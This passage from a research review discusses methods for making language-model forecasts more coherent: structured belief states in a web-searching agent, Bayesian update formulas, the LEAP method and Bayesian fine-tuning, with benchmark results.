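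This makes sense because the training never used the correct answers. It taught the model to reach its eventual opinion sooner, even if that opinion was wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct. The training also makes drift unreliable as a warning sign, since low drift in a model trained this way may only mean that the training worked.

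### Writing down the belief at every step

Other methods try to improve how a model uses evidence, which may also make its forecasts more orderly. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that searches the web for up to ten steps before giving a forecast. At each step it records a probability, its confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the open questions, and it carries this belief state into the next step. Murphy contrasts this with systems that run all their searches at once and then reason about the results.

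To test whether the belief state helps, Murphy compared the agent with a version that kept the full history of searches but wrote no belief state. Both versions answered about 400 ForecastBench questions, with five runs averaged for each. Scores use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50.

| Model | Without belief state | Change with belief state | Change on market questions only |
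|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Accuracy rose for two models and fell slightly for the third, GPT-5.4, though that decline could be due to chance. The two models that improved also became much steadier from run to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's typical spread between runs on market questions fell from 9.4 points to 3.0, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly.

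Greater steadiness would explain only a small part of the improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score on market questions fell by about 0.020. Less noise in an average of five runs would account for only about 0.0016 of that, or somewhat more if the runs disagreed mainly on a few questions.

The market price may be a better explanation. It was in the prompt, and repeating it would have scored 81.5 on these questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the belief state, so its research had made its forecasts worse than the market price. With the belief state, it scored 84.2. About half of that gain just brought it back up to the market's score, perhaps because writing down a probability at each step kept its forecasts closer to the price. Murphy doesn't know why the belief state helped, and mentions better search queries as another possibility.

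The belief state may also replace most of the history. In a separate test with 100 questions, Murphy deleted everything except the original instructions, the latest belief state and the newest search result. On the 92 questions where all the runs finished, the score rose from 72.7 to 75.1. The increase could be chance, but deleting the older material did not appear to lower the score.

One of Murphy's examples shows why a developer shouldn't simply penalise large updates. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and it didn't. In the best of five runs, the agent's estimate started at 50%, fell to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, and jumped to 65% after the agent found the president's executive order. It stayed there for several more searches. The agent had already noticed that the site used fixed map images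 and that somebody would have to edit them by hand. With no new evidence, it put these two facts together and submitted 28%.

With the outcome included, that stream has a movement of 0.78, about three times what a rational forecaster starting at 50% should average. Averaging the final answer with the previous one would have produced about 46%, a much worse forecast. The last jump was a correction that the agent could have made earlier, but it still improved the forecast.

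### Leaving the arithmetic to a formula

Murphy's agent doesn't apply Bayes' rule. It reads the evidence and writes a new number. To see whether real Bayesian updating would do better, Murphy replayed the agent's evidence on 80 questions and had Gemini 3 Flash rate each set of search results twice. One rating, from 0 to 10, was for how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and the other was for how typical they would be if it weren't. A formula then updated the forecast:

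new log-odds = old log-odds + α × ln[(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

The constant α reduces the effect of each update because articles often repeat the same facts. With ratings of 8 and 3 and an α of 0.35, a forecast of 30% rises to 37%.

The formula's updates were more orderly but less accurate than the agent's own. The starting forecasts alone scored 63.1, the best of eight versions of the formula scored 65.7, and the agent's own forecasts scored 70.4. Murphy chose α using the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the formula. The comparison may still be slightly unfair to the formula, because Flash supplied the ratings, while most of Murphy's agents ran on the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the formula can't fix bad ratings. When the ratings came from the full search results without any earlier context, the best α was only 0.05, so they were barely worth using.

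*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a similar idea. Its method first sets a prior, from historical data if possible. It then shows the model each piece of evidence on its own and asks how strongly it supports each possible answer. A formula turns these judgements into numbers and combines them with the prior. Because the formula multiplies the numbers together, the order of the evidence can't affect the result.

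All five models tested chose the right answer more often with LEAP than when given all the same evidence in one prompt, by between 2 and 8 percentage points. The questions included forecasts and difficult research questions. The Brier score improved clearly for three of the models and was about the same or slightly worse for the other two.

The researchers also checked whether something simpler could explain the gains, using one set of questions and one model:

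| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same, with LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| The same, with the prior and two answers averaged | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without its prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping evidence from the same source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The method in the third row uses about as much computation as LEAP, so extra computation doesn't explain the result. The prior accounts for a little over a quarter of the improvement in the Brier score, and without it LEAP did worse than the single prompt. Grouping evidence also matters, because ten articles that repeat one report would otherwise count ten times.

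Accuracy rose with LEAP and fell with Murphy's formula, although both use Bayes' rule. The most important difference is probably the baseline. LEAP was compared with a model that read everything at once, while Murphy's formula was compared with an agent that already weighed the evidence at each step and chose what to look for next. LEAP also removes repeated evidence, whereas Murphy's formula reduces the weight of all evidence equally. Nobody seems to have run LEAP on the evidence from Murphy's agent, which would be the obvious way to test these explanations.

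### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a Bayesian reasoner instead of handing the calculation to a formula. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) repeated the main test with Qiu's models and then examined the models' internal workings.

The task is to recommend flights to a user with unknown tastes. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the user prefers. A simple program can solve this with Bayes' rule, by assigning a probability to every combination of tastes and raising the probability of those that fit the user's choices.

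Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another on the correct answers, which were the flights that users preferred. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the models with the program. The copy trained on the program's recommendations made the same choice as the program 84% of the time, and the copy trained on the correct answers did so 69% of the time. The untrained model's rate was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

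These figures measure how often the model agreed with the program, not how often the user was happy. But the program makes close to the best use of the available information, so more agreement should usually mean better recommendations. A model probably learns more from the program's guesses than from the correct answers because the guesses reflect what the evidence so far supports, whereas a user's early choices are largely unpredictable.

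Changing the order of the earlier rounds shouldn't affect the recommendation, and it made no significant difference to how often either trained model agreed with the program. Both models therefore passed this coherence test, which alone would not have shown that one was clearly better at the task.

The two models did differ in their mistakes. When the first model disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last choice. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 26%. The researchers also read each model's beliefs about the user's tastes from its internal activity, and the first model's beliefs were closer to the program's. When they copied those beliefs into the second model, it agreed with the program more often, though still less often than the first model did.

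This is the best evidence here that training can improve a model's beliefs as well as how it updates them. The training requires a teacher that can calculate the right response to each piece of evidence. That is easy with invented users whose tastes never change, but no program can calculate exactly how much a general's defection should change a forecast about Assad.
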